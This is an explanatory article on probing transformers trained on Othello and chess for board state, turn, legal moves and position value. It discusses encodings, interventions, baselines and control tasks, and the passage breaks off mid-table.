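# Probing game-playing transformers for board state, legal moves and position value

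## What is probing for the parts of a game?

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal activity carries. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers record these activations and train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as a word's part of speech or the colour of a disc on a board. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training data, the property is decodable from the activations.

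Board games suit probing because an ordinary program can replay a game and list what stands on every square after every move, which supplies the correct answers. The task of playing also splits into familiar parts. A player needs to know where the pieces are, whose turn it is, which moves the rules allow and, to play well, which positions are worth reaching. Researchers train a separate probe for each of these sub-components. They often take a successful probe as evidence that the network contains a matching mechanism, but that inference needs several further premises, and the support for them varies a good deal between networks.

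Much of the work concerns Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations* to find out whether such a network only memorises surface correlations or builds an internal model of the process that produces its data, in this case the game.

### Othello, and one position

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, every move must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means enclosing an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the same colour. The move flips every disc it encloses, in all directions, to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move forfeits the turn,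 but passing is otherwise not allowed. The game ends when neither side can move, and the colour with more discs wins.

Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns, so C4 lies directly below B4. Black starts on D4 and E5, white on D5 and E4. (The World Othello Federation's sample game starts from the mirror image, with black on D5 and E4, so its list of opening moves looks different.)

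Suppose black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between black discs on C5 and E5, so it flips to black. White's only remaining disc is on E4, so every white move must trap a black disc between E4 and the new disc. White can play C4, which flips D4; C6, which flips D5; or E6, which flips E5. In the diagram, B is black, W is white and an asterisk marks a legal move for white.

```
    1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
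A   . . . . . . . .
B   . . . . . . . .
C   . . . * B * . .
D   . . . B B . . .
E   . . . W B * . .
F   . . . . . . . .
G   . . . . . . . .
H   . . . . . . . .
```

A researcher who wanted to train probes on this position would need the following labels.

| Target | Possible labels | Correct label after C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Board, absolute encoding | black, white or empty, for each square | C5, D4, D5 and E5 black; E4 white; the other 59 empty |
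| Board, relative encoding | mine, yours or empty, for each square | E4 mine; C5, D4, D5 and E5 yours; the other 59 empty |
| Player to move | black or white | white |
| Flipped discs | flipped or not, for each square | D5 flipped; the rest not |
| Legal moves | legal or not, for each of the 60 squares outside the centre | C4, C6 and E6 legal; the other 57 not |

The table assigns the relative labels from the viewpoint of the player to move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) assigns them by timestep instead, with black's discs labelled "mine" at odd timesteps and "yours" at even ones. If the two conventions give opposite labels throughout a game, only the class names differ, and a probe scores the same under either. A forfeited turn creates a real difference between them, because the move list has no entry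 for a pass. Counting moves shows whose turn it is until the first pass, but gives the wrong player afterwards.

Most of the flipped-disc labels are "not flipped". A probe that always gave that answer would be correct on 63 of the 64 squares here, so Nanda and colleagues score the flipped-disc probe by F1, which combines the share of its "flipped" answers that are correct with the share of flipped discs it finds.

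All the labels in the table follow from the move list and the rules. In principle, so does the value of a position, meaning how good it is for the player to move, since one could follow every continuation to the end of the game. In practice there are far too many continuations, so researchers have to use some other standard for value. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used the total evaluation score from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that adds up scores for material, king safety, mobility and so on. This score was one of the probe targets for AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself.

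The final result of the game or the network's own estimate could also serve as the standard. These standards can disagree, since a position may be lost against perfect play but comfortable against a club player, and its value would differ again if both sides moved at random. A value probe therefore measures agreement with one particular standard. When a probe scores badly against Stockfish's evaluations, the network may be a poor evaluator, or it may just evaluate differently from Stockfish.

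### How a transformer predicts the next move

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, but far smaller. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives its size as 8 layers and 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It takes the moves so far as input and gives each token a probability of being the next move. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the move that was actually played.

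For the version that most later work uses, Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of legal but aimless moves. Nanda and colleagues describe the moves as chosen uniformly from the legal ones. If so, the ideal prediction at every point in the game gives each legal move the same probability. After C5, for example, it gives one third each to C4, C6 and E6. Training therefore rewards the model for predicting which moves are legal, although the data don't include the board, the colours or the flips.

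Inside the network, each move position $t$ has its own vector of 512 numbers. It begins as a learned vector for the move at that position, and each layer adds to it twice. With $x_t^l$ for the vector on entry to layer $l$, and with the notation of Nanda and colleagues slightly adapted,

$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t^l + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_l^h(x_{\le t}^l), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_t^{\text{mid}}).$$

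The terms $\text{Att}_l^h$ are attention heads, eight per layer. Each head takes a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions and adds it to the vector at position $t$. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with one hidden layer, processes each position separately. The running sum $x_t$ is the residual stream. After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector at the final position into 60 scores, and the softmax function, $\text{softmax}(z)_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns these into probabilities that add up to one.

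Only attention heads move information from one position to another, so if a probe recovers the whole board from the vector at move 20, attention must have brought in whatever was needed about moves 1 to 19. The residual stream is a sum, so any weighted sum of its entries splits exactly into contributions from each head, each MLP and the initial vector. Nanda and colleagues give this as a reason to look for quantities that a weighted sum can recover, because one can then trace where they came from.

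### What a probe is, by formula

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) has a compact description of the standard procedure. One freezes the trained network, picks a layer, and fits a separate linear map from its 512 activations to 64 × 3 scores, three for each square of the board. For a single square the linear probe is

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $W$ holds three rows of 512 weights, one row for each label. Each row picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's answer is the label whose direction matches $x$ best.

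The nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues puts a hidden layer in between:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x)),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The hidden layer makes a real difference to what the probe can recover. Take a quantity that is true when exactly one of two activations is high. No single weighted sum will detect it, because raising either activation on its own would have to push the score up and raising both would have to bring it back down. A few hidden units can do it easily. That extra power is also the trouble with nonlinear probes, since a probe that can combine activations in this way is doing some computing on its own account.

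For a target on a continuous scale, such as an engine's score, the probe is a regression, $w \cdot x + b$. Its success is usually measured by $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for. $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

The researchers all fit the probe's weights on some positions and report its score on others, but they differ in how strictly they separate the two sets. Li and colleagues split pairs of activations and labels at random, 80 to 20, so neighbouring positions from one game can appear in both sets. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 games held out from training. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions before splitting theirs.

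### Networks that receive moves and networks that receive the board

How much we can learn from a successful probe depends heavily on the network's input. Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, which makes the board an informative target, although part of the board can be read easily from that list. The token for C5 shows that C5 is no longer empty, and Li and colleagues note that telling occupied squares from empty ones is a linear function of the input. The colour of D5 does not appear in the list, and getting it right means combining C5 with the starting position and the flipping rule. After one move, a table with four entries would be enough, since there are only four possible games, but later in the game there are too many possible sequences for such a table to be feasible.

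AlphaZero receives the board as input, so a probe could read the position before the network had computed anything. The input is a stack of 8×8 grids. The first twelve mark the positions of the two sides' kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and another gives the side to play. In the usual configuration, the input also covers the seven preceding positions. The designers list the playing side's pieces separately from the opponent's and turn the board to face the player to move, so finding "mine" and "yours" inside AlphaZero would tell us how they chose to encode the board.

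The targets worth probing in such networks are those that take work to compute from the position: its value, tactical features such as threats, or the moves a good player would make two or three turns later. As a check, McGrath and colleagues train the same probe on the raw input and on the inner layers, and find that many chess concepts are easier to predict from the inner layers.

A similar caution applies at the output end, and to both kinds of network. Othello-GPT's own output layer is, in effect, a linear probe for the next move that came with the network. Given that the network's top-ranked move is almost always legal, nobody should be surprised to find legal moves decodable from its last layer; the interesting question is how early they appear, and what they come from. AlphaZero has an output for value, which training fits to the results of its own games, so its last layers are bound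 to carry some estimate of who is winning. (The complete program also searches through possible continuations before it moves. The probes read only the network, which evaluates a position in a single pass.)

### Four claims, and the assumptions between them

People who report that a network "represents the board" may mean several different things. The disc on D5 can illustrate each one.

1. The quantity is decodable. A probe can tell from the activations, in games outside its training data, that D5 is black.
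2. The network computed it. The layers did some work to make D5's colour available, beyond passing on what was already easy to get from the input.
3. The output depends on it. If an experimenter changes the encoded colour of D5 and leaves the move list alone, the predicted moves change to match.
4. Identified components compute it and hand it on. Particular heads and MLP units work out that D5 has flipped, and particular later ones take that result and raise the probability of C6.

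If D5 were white and everything else stayed as in the diagram, white's legal moves would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. The model's predicted moves should therefore lose C6 and gain B5, D3 and F5. No legal game reaches that board after one move, because black's disc on C5 would have flipped nothing, so a match would be hard to explain by memory of similar games. Experiments like this are called interventions, and Li and colleagues included unreachable boards in theirs.

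The data-processing inequality complicates the inference that a network computes a property because a probe can decode it. The inequality states that if $Z_2$ depends on $X$ only through $Z_1$, then $I(X;Z_1) \ge I(X;Z_2)$, where $I$ measures how much information one variable contains about another. No layer can therefore contain more information about the board than the input does. In Othello, the move list fixes the board completely, so the input already contains all the information about it, and the network can only keep that information or lose some. McGrath and colleagues, who discuss this problem at length, compare an image with an encrypted copy, which contains the same information but is useless to a person looking at it. On their view, the layers make information available to a reader with limited computing power, and the probe stands in for such a reader.

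If that is right, "computed" only makes sense relative to a probe of a given strength. A powerful enough probe could take activations that merely store the moves, replay the game, and report a board that the network never computed. Inferring that the network computed the board therefore assumes that the probe is too weak to do this, and that no simple cue would have produced the same score. For example, no disc can reach a corner in the opening moves, so a probe that picked up only the move number would still predict the corners correctly at that stage. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists spurious correlations of this general kind among the weaknesses of probing. Garg (2026), in the preprint *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that an $R^2$ of 0.6 may reflect only what is already evident from the input, and that the score means little without knowing how well simple input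 features would have done.

A probe can recover a quantity that plays no part in a network's output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. Good enough instruments might let someone work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. In Othello, if a network encodes each square as mine, yours or empty in a form that weighted sums can recover, then adding up those sums gives roughly the difference between the two players' disc counts. A linear probe for who is ahead would therefore do well as a by-product of the board encoding. But who is ahead has no bearing on which moves are legal, so a network trained on random legal games does not need this information.

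This is why Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats decodability and causal use as separate claims, with probes as the main evidence for decodability and interventions as the main evidence for causal use. Interventions rest on their own assumption that the edit changes the colour of D5 and nothing else that the later layers respond to. An edit to the residual stream also shows only that something downstream depends on a direction in it, and every earlier head and MLP could have contributed to that direction. Millière and Buckner require more of a mechanistic explanation. It has to identify the parts, specify what each one does, and show how their interactions and organisation produce the behaviour.

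Probing for these parts also assumes that the network divides the task as people do. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises earlier research as having found a two-step procedure, in which the network first updates its board and then uses the board to predict legal moves, as a programmer's code would. A network could instead store, for each empty square and each direction, whether a row of the opponent's discs leads from that square to one of the current player's. After C5, the entry for C6 along the diagonal through D5 would be true, so the network could tell that C6 was legal without consulting a board. A board probe might still do fairly well on such a network, since the stored facts contain a lot of information about where the discs are. The same concern applies to chess, where categories like king safety and mobility come from the people who wrote Stockfish's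 evaluation. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation between human concepts and the network's activations, not causation.

A mismatch can also make a probe fail where it should have succeeded. A probe tests only for the labels it is given, so a poor score may mean that the quantity is missing or that the network represents it in different terms. Freeborn gives Othello-GPT as a mild example. Li and colleagues got poor results when they trained linear probes to label its squares black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" for the same network and got almost every square right.

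## Does Othello-GPT encode the board, and in what form?

Before looking inside the network, Li and colleagues measured how well it had learned to predict legal moves. They trained one version on 20 million random games and another on human championship games from two online collections of 7,605 and 132,921 games. Across all positions in games held out from training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time in the version trained on random games, 5.17% in the championship version, and 93.29% in an untrained network of the same design. The championship version had less than 1% as much training data, and it was trained to predict strong players' moves, which are only some of the legal ones. Either difference could account for its higher error rate.

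To test whether memorising games could explain such scores, Li and colleagues generated another 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5. Black has four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on these games still had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences it had never received, which memory of whole sequences can't explain. However, the network might still apply many local rules of thumb to the move list without representing the board, and such rules could carry over to games with a new opening. The next step was therefore to probe the activations.

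### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained separate probes on the output of each layer to label every square black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong.

| Layer | Linear, random games | Linear, championship games | Nonlinear, random games | Nonlinear, championship games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 23.8 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
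| 3 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 23.6 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 23.7 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 1.7 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 24.3 | 4.6 | 12.4 |

The linear probes never got below 20% error, close to their error on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes reached 1.7%. Chance variation can't explain the gap, because the error rates had standard deviations of 0.1 percentage points or less over 100 repetitions with different random seeds.

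The linear probes could find the discs but could hardly tell what colour they were. The best one had an error rate of 20%, but about 53% of the squares in the data are empty, and whether a square is empty is easy to read from the move list. If that probe got all the empty squares right, its errors all fell on the remaining 47%, so it gave the wrong colour for about 43% of the discs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

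The nonlinear probes became more accurate with more hidden units. With a moderate number, they were most accurate for squares that had last changed some moves ago, and less accurate for squares that had just changed or had stayed the same for a long time. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network's encoding is uncertain for a while after each change and that older information fades. They concluded from the contrast between the linear and nonlinear probes that the network represents the board, but in a way that is "nonlinear in an essential way". The claim that the network represents the board has held up much better than the claim that the representation is nonlinear.

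### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda and colleagues used linear probes on the same trained network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". On the best layer, the probe was 99.6% accurate, or about one wrong square for every four boards. In the same study, linear probes for black, white and empty reached 75.0% at best, an average of 16 wrong squares per board. Nonlinear probes for black, white and empty reached 98.7%, slightly below the best linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty".

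(The layer numbers in these studies do not line up. Li and colleagues count from the output of the first layer, while Nanda and colleagues start from zero, and their zero seems to mean different things for different probes. At layer zero, the linear black-white-empty probe scores 62.2% and the mine-yours-empty probe 90.9%. The second figure can hardly come from the vector that enters the first layer, since at that point even the easier question of whether a square is empty gave only 76.8%. It probably belongs to the first layer's output. When *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* places accuracy above 99% "from the end of layer four onwards", that is probably the fifth layer in the numbering of the table above.)

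Why should the choice of labels make such a difference? For a square with a disc on it, let $c$ be the disc's colour, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. Let $p$ be the player to move, coded in the same way, and let $r$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to that player and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Then

$$c = r \times p.$$

There are four cases:

| Disc belongs to | Player to move | $r$ | $p$ | $c$ | Colour |
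|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| player to move | black | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| player to move | white | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| opponent | black | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| opponent | white | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

The disc is white exactly when $r$ and $p$ differ. Logicians call this relation an exclusive-or. It is the case mentioned earlier that no weighted sum can detect, and the proof is short. Suppose that a linear probe has access to $r$ and $p$ and forms the score $ar + bp + k$, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

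$$a + b + k > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + k > 0.$$

Adding these gives $2k > 0$. The two white cases require

$$a - b + k < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + k < 0,$$

and adding these gives $2k < 0$. No choice of $a$, $b$ and $k$ satisfies all four conditions.

A linear rule could get three of the four cases right, but training won't normally find such a rule because probes are fitted to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the four cases are equally common, the best fit under this loss sets $a$, $b$ and $k$ to zero, so the probe can only guess, with 50% accuracy. This is fairly close to the estimate above that the best linear probe got the colour right for about 57% of discs.

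A nonlinear probe has no such difficulty. Two hidden units are enough, since

$$r \times p = \text{ReLU}(r + p) + \text{ReLU}(-r - p) - 1,$$

and if we code an empty square as $r = 0$, the formula correctly gives 0 for that too. So the nonlinear probes could have read $r$ and $p$, both available as weighted sums, and done the multiplication themselves. Nobody has to suppose that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form. The derivation doesn't prove that the original probes worked this way, but once a linear probe gets 99.6% of squares right there is very little left for a nonlinear encoding to explain.

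Because $p$ changes sign with every move, $r$ also changes sign for each disc already on the board unless that disc flips, which is odd from a human point of view. For example, suppose black opens with C5 and white replies C4, which flips the disc on D4 from black to white. D4 is labelled "yours" both before and after the reply, because the player to move has changed along with the disc's colour. The discs on D5 and E4 do not flip, but D5 goes from "yours" to "mine" and E4 from "mine" to "yours". These changes cause a transformer no special difficulty, because it has a separate vector for each move position and does not need to update one stored board.

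Encoding discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the task. The rules are the same for both colours, so the network can use one procedure to find legal moves, where an absolute encoding would need two. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports the same relabelling and makes the same argument. Nanda and colleagues call the relative labels sensible "in hindsight" and warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

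Their warning applies to the word "nonlinear" as well as to the labels. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Similarly, a failed linear probe shows only that the chosen labels are not available as weighted sums of the activations. The poor scores in 2022 measured this correctly, but it was wrong to generalize from these labels to the board itself.

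### The player to move

The formula $c = r \times p$ relates the board to the player to move, $p$. If nobody ever passed, black would make the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones, so a network could get $p$ from the number of moves so far. Such networks usually add a learned vector for each position in the sequence to their input, and a linear probe could read odd or even from that vector. We would therefore learn very little about the network from a high probe score for $p$.

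The network needs to sort the earlier moves into those of the player to move and those of the opponent. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, at alternate positions in the sequence. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* counted such heads in a retrained eight-layer network. They made up nearly all the heads in layers three and four, but only about a fifth in layer seven. We would expect this if the middle layers were still computing who owns each disc. Once ownership is settled, the legal moves follow from "mine", "yours" and "empty" alone.

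After a forced pass, the odd-even labels used by Nanda and colleagues are wrong about whose turn it is until somebody passes again, because the move list omits passes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* has the same problem because it ties the player's colour to the length of the input sequence, even though it states the rule on passing.

If the network encoded each disc relative to the player whose turn it is, while the researchers' labels followed the odd-even rule, every disc's label would be reversed after a first pass, and a good probe would appear to get all of them wrong. Because the overall error is 0.4%, this can have affected only a tiny share of the test positions. Alternatively, the network's own encoding may follow the move count, in which case it needs some correction to predict legal moves after a pass.

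Nanda and colleagues report that probe accuracy drops towards the end of the game. They suggest that the network may not compute the full board at that stage because simpler methods suffice, or that it may use other methods because it has difficulty computing the board. Reversed labels would produce a similar drop, because passes happen mostly when few empty squares remain. Comparing probe accuracy just before and just after a pass would be an easy way to test whether reversed labels contribute to the drop.

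*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) avoids the problem by treating a pass as a move with its own token. The players then alternate strictly in the move list, so counting moves is enough to tell who played each one throughout the game.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) provides more direct evidence on turns. It sorts illegal moves into three classes: moves onto occupied squares, moves that flank nothing, and moves out of turn, which would have been legal for the opponent. Linear probes on Othello-GPT's residual stream after layer 5 could distinguish moves out of turn from both legal moves and the other two classes. This distinction doesn't require a separate variable for the player to move, because swapping "mine" and "yours" across the board turns one player's legal moves into the other's. The finding is consistent with a board encoded relative to the player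 to move.

### Smaller networks

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* examines how large a network must be before the board can be decoded from it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained networks with one to eight layers, and either one or eight attention heads per layer, on more than 20 million random games. They tested each network on 29,500 predictions from 500 games. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time, while the larger ones did so more than 99% of the time.

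All the networks encoded the relative board linearly to some extent. Probe accuracy depended mainly on how many layers the activations had passed through, and much less on how many layers remained. The first layer gave similar scores in networks with one, four and eight layers. In the eight-layer network, accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth. With black and white labels, accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer, so the old labels fail in more than one trained network.

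Much of the surprisingly high 90.8% score after one layer comes from the easy part of the task, telling empty squares from occupied ones. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could do this with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads alone. If the same holds here, confusion between empty and occupied squares accounts for only about one percentage point of the 9.2% error, and the rest must come from discs assigned to the wrong owner, which would be roughly one disc in six. After the sixth layer, at most about one disc in a hundred is assigned to the wrong owner, so the later layers mostly add the correct ownership of discs that have flipped.

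The one-layer network makes mostly legal predictions and has a decodable board, but its predictions do not seem to depend on that board. When the researchers edited the encoded board, the network's predictions did not change to match, whereas those of a network with four layers and one head did.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* covers seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision.

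### Squares and colours as separate factors

A linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 directions, three for each of 64 squares. Nothing in its design connects the direction for "C5 is mine" with those for "C6 is mine" or "C5 is empty". The network's encoding may well be more structured. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, using a probe that has to build all 192 directions from shared parts.

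Their probe learns one vector $q_s$ for each square and one vector $f_k$ for each label (mine, yours or empty). A linear map turns the activations $x$ into a matrix $B(x)$, and the score for label $k$ on square $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s,k) = q_s^{\top} B(x)\, f_k.$$

The probe therefore uses the same vector for "mine" on every square and the same vector for C5 with every label. The score for a given square and label is still a weighted sum of the activations, so this is a restricted linear probe, and an ordinary linear probe can do everything it does.

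With 52 numbers per square and 2 per label, this probe reached 99% accuracy on the seventh of eight layers. It used 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. The labels again follow odd and even timesteps. One of the two label dimensions separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates "mine" from "yours".

To test whether the 192 directions were merely redundant, in which case any compression would have worked, Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probe with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix by one of lower rank. With the same number of parameters as the tensor product probe, the compressed version reached only 85%. It needed 50% more parameters to reach 99%.

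This comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe, because it was trained directly on the labels, while the decomposition only approximates already trained weights. The compression is also fairly modest. Only differences between the three scores matter, so each square needs two independent directions, or 128 in all, compared with the 104 entries in $B(x)$. Lee and colleagues point out that with 64 numbers per square there would be no compression, and the probe would just be the ordinary one rewritten.

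Nobody gave the network or the probe any information about which squares are next to each other, but about 60% of the nearest neighbours of each square's learned vector are the vectors of squares next to it on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors.

Some of this would appear even without Othello-GPT, since neighbouring squares in real games tend to have related contents. Li and colleagues had noticed a grid-like pattern in their probe weights, and a jumbled version of it for an untrained network. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, made by summing a random vector for each square and its contents on real boards. The figure was 24% for these activations and 3% when the boards were randomly coloured. So some of the geometry does seem to come from the network's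 activations. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network multiplies square vectors by colour vectors, or that it uses these factors at all.

### Several rule sets in one network

In all these experiments the network learns a single game, so a given list of moves always leads to the same board. Chawla and colleagues removed this constraint. They trained eight-layer networks on 20 million games of one variant, or on 40 million games drawn equally from two. Apart from standard Othello, which they call Classic, they used three variants:

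- NoMidFlip allows the same moves in any given position, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line.
- DelFlank starts from a more spread-out position. A player may move next to any disc of their own colour, and enclosed discs disappear from the board.
- Iago is Classic with a scrambled vocabulary, in which each token stands for a different square.

The networks learned every game well, scoring between 0.983 and 0.997 on a scale where 0 means uniform guessing and 1 means exactly the ideal probabilities. Linear probes that classify squares as mine, yours or empty worked for every game, though less well in early layers and in networks that had learned two games.

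A network trained on two games mostly uses the same board representation for both. In the network trained on Classic and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers, where 1 means identical directions. For Classic and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after Chawla and colleagues rotated one set of directions to fit the other as closely as possible. The baseline for the rotated figure is 0.68, because the rotation is flexible enough to bring even shuffled probes to that level. Editing the board with the other game's probe also changed predictions nearly as well as using the matching one.

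Rotation raised the agreement between the probe directions for Iago and Classic from almost none (0.03) to almost perfect (0.98). A single rotation also worked for whole activation vectors. When the researchers fed the network a Classic game and rotated its activations at any one of the first seven layers, they got nearly perfect predictions for the corresponding Iago game. The form of the encoding evidently doesn't depend on which token stands for which square.

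Classic and NoMidFlip are harder to encode together, because the same moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network shares its encoding where the games agree. The more often a square's contents differ between the two games, the more its probe directions differ, and by layer eight this relationship accounts for 95% of the variation between squares. In layers one to four, a probe for identifying the game did no better than one given only the raw moves, but it reached about 90% from layer five on.

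Chawla and colleagues traced this signal to the MLP in layer four, one attention head in layer five and the layer-five MLP. On openings that fit both games, pushing these components towards one game changed which moves the network favoured. Moves legal only in Classic originally received 0.48 of the probability on moves legal in just one of the games. Their share rose to 0.68 with a push towards Classic and fell to 0.01 with a push towards NoMidFlip.

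The results differed when the second game was DelFlank, which allows so many more moves that a random DelFlank game soon includes one that is illegal in Classic. Of 20 million such games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to be legal in both games at move 5 and only about 19 at move 10. On longer sequences that are legal in both, the layer-five probe for the Classic board was right on about 99% of squares, but the probe for the DelFlank board was right on only 67%. Pushing layer two towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank figure to 77%. The DelFlank probe had worked well on ordinary DelFlank games, so this rise indicates that part of the missing board was still recoverable, though training had rarely rewarded the network for keeping it. The researchers tested one architecture on equal mixtures of two games and trained each network only once, so we don't know how far the pattern depends on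 the architecture, the mixture or the particular training run.

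## What does a high probe score show?

Linear probes classify 99.6% of board squares correctly from Othello-GPT's activations when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". To judge that figure, we need to know how well a probe could score even if the network didn't represent the board. One label may be so common that a constant answer does well, or the target may be easy to predict directly from the input. The probe may also have learned to do the task itself, like the one imagined earlier that replays the game from stored moves.

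### Scores that need no trained network

The simplest strategy for predicting an Othello board is to call every square empty. Li and colleagues give its error rate as 52.95% in the main text and 47% in a footnote. Four squares start full and each move fills one more, so over a 60-move game about 30 of the 64 squares are empty on average, or 47%. The strategy is therefore wrong about 53% of the time, and the footnote seems to report its accuracy as its error rate. The earlier estimate was that the best linear black-white-empty probe gave the wrong colour for about 43% of discs. With discs on 53% of the squares, that estimate drops to about 38%.

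Knowing how far the game has progressed also helps to guess a square's label. Nanda and colleagues used 60,000 training games to find the most common label for each square at each point in the game. Always guessing that label was right 61.8% of the time. Garg got 62% by training classifiers on only the move number and the square's location. Neither method uses a network's activations or even the list of moves.

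When the input is text, the wording alone can reveal far more about the property being probed. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on the chatbot Llama-2-Chat could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy. Garg trained a classifier on counts of words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using a language model, and it reached 92–98%. Language models had written these conversations by playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained clues to that attribute by design. The chatbot may still represent its users' attributes, but these scores don't show whether it does.

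### Untrained networks as a baseline

A common check is to train the same probe on a network whose weights still have their random starting values. Random layers scramble the move list but don't necessarily destroy the information in it, so the probe can still recover whatever was easy to read from the input.

Li and colleagues got 71.1–73.3% with linear probes on an untrained network, depending on the layer. That is about what we'd expect from detecting empty squares alone, since a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score 47 + 53/2 = 73.5%. Training the network raised the best linear score for these labels only to 79.6%.

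The nonlinear probes reached at most 74.6% accuracy on the untrained network and 98.3% on the trained one. This is good evidence that they could not simply replay the game from a scrambled move list. On the trained network, though, they may have calculated a disc's colour instead of reading it directly, by multiplying ownership (the current player's or the opponent's) by turn. The untrained baseline can't test this, because an untrained network has not computed whose disc it is, so the probe has nothing to multiply.

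Nanda and colleagues report a very different baseline, 33.9–37% for a linear probe on an untrained network of the same design. This is close to the one in three expected from guessing among three labels at random, and lower than the 47% from always answering "empty", which a properly fitted probe should be able to match. They don't explain the low score. They may have used a probe fitted to the trained network, as they applied Othello-GPT's trained output layer to an untrained network for another baseline in the same paper. But this is a guess, and they describe the probe as fitted to the untrained network. The probe may instead have converged poorly.

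The discrepancy barely affects the 99.6% result, which is far above both baselines, but it matters much more for the old labels. If the baseline is 73%, training the network added very little to what a linear probe could recover about black and white, whereas if it is 35%, training more than doubled the score.

Even a sound random-network baseline can mislead. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to predict parts of speech from layers of ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. The probes were 97.2% accurate on the first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on an untrained layer, so the second layer seemed to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the untrained layer scored well because the word might be easier to identify from it, and a word's identity is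 a good predictor of its part of speech. To test this, they needed to measure how accurate a probe could be by memorising words.

### Control tasks and selectivity

They did this with a control task, which keeps the inputs and the set of labels but makes the labels meaningless. For parts of speech, it works as follows:

1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as in real text.
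2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on other sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from its accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The only way to do well on the control task is to recognise each word and memorise its arbitrary tag. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

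| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
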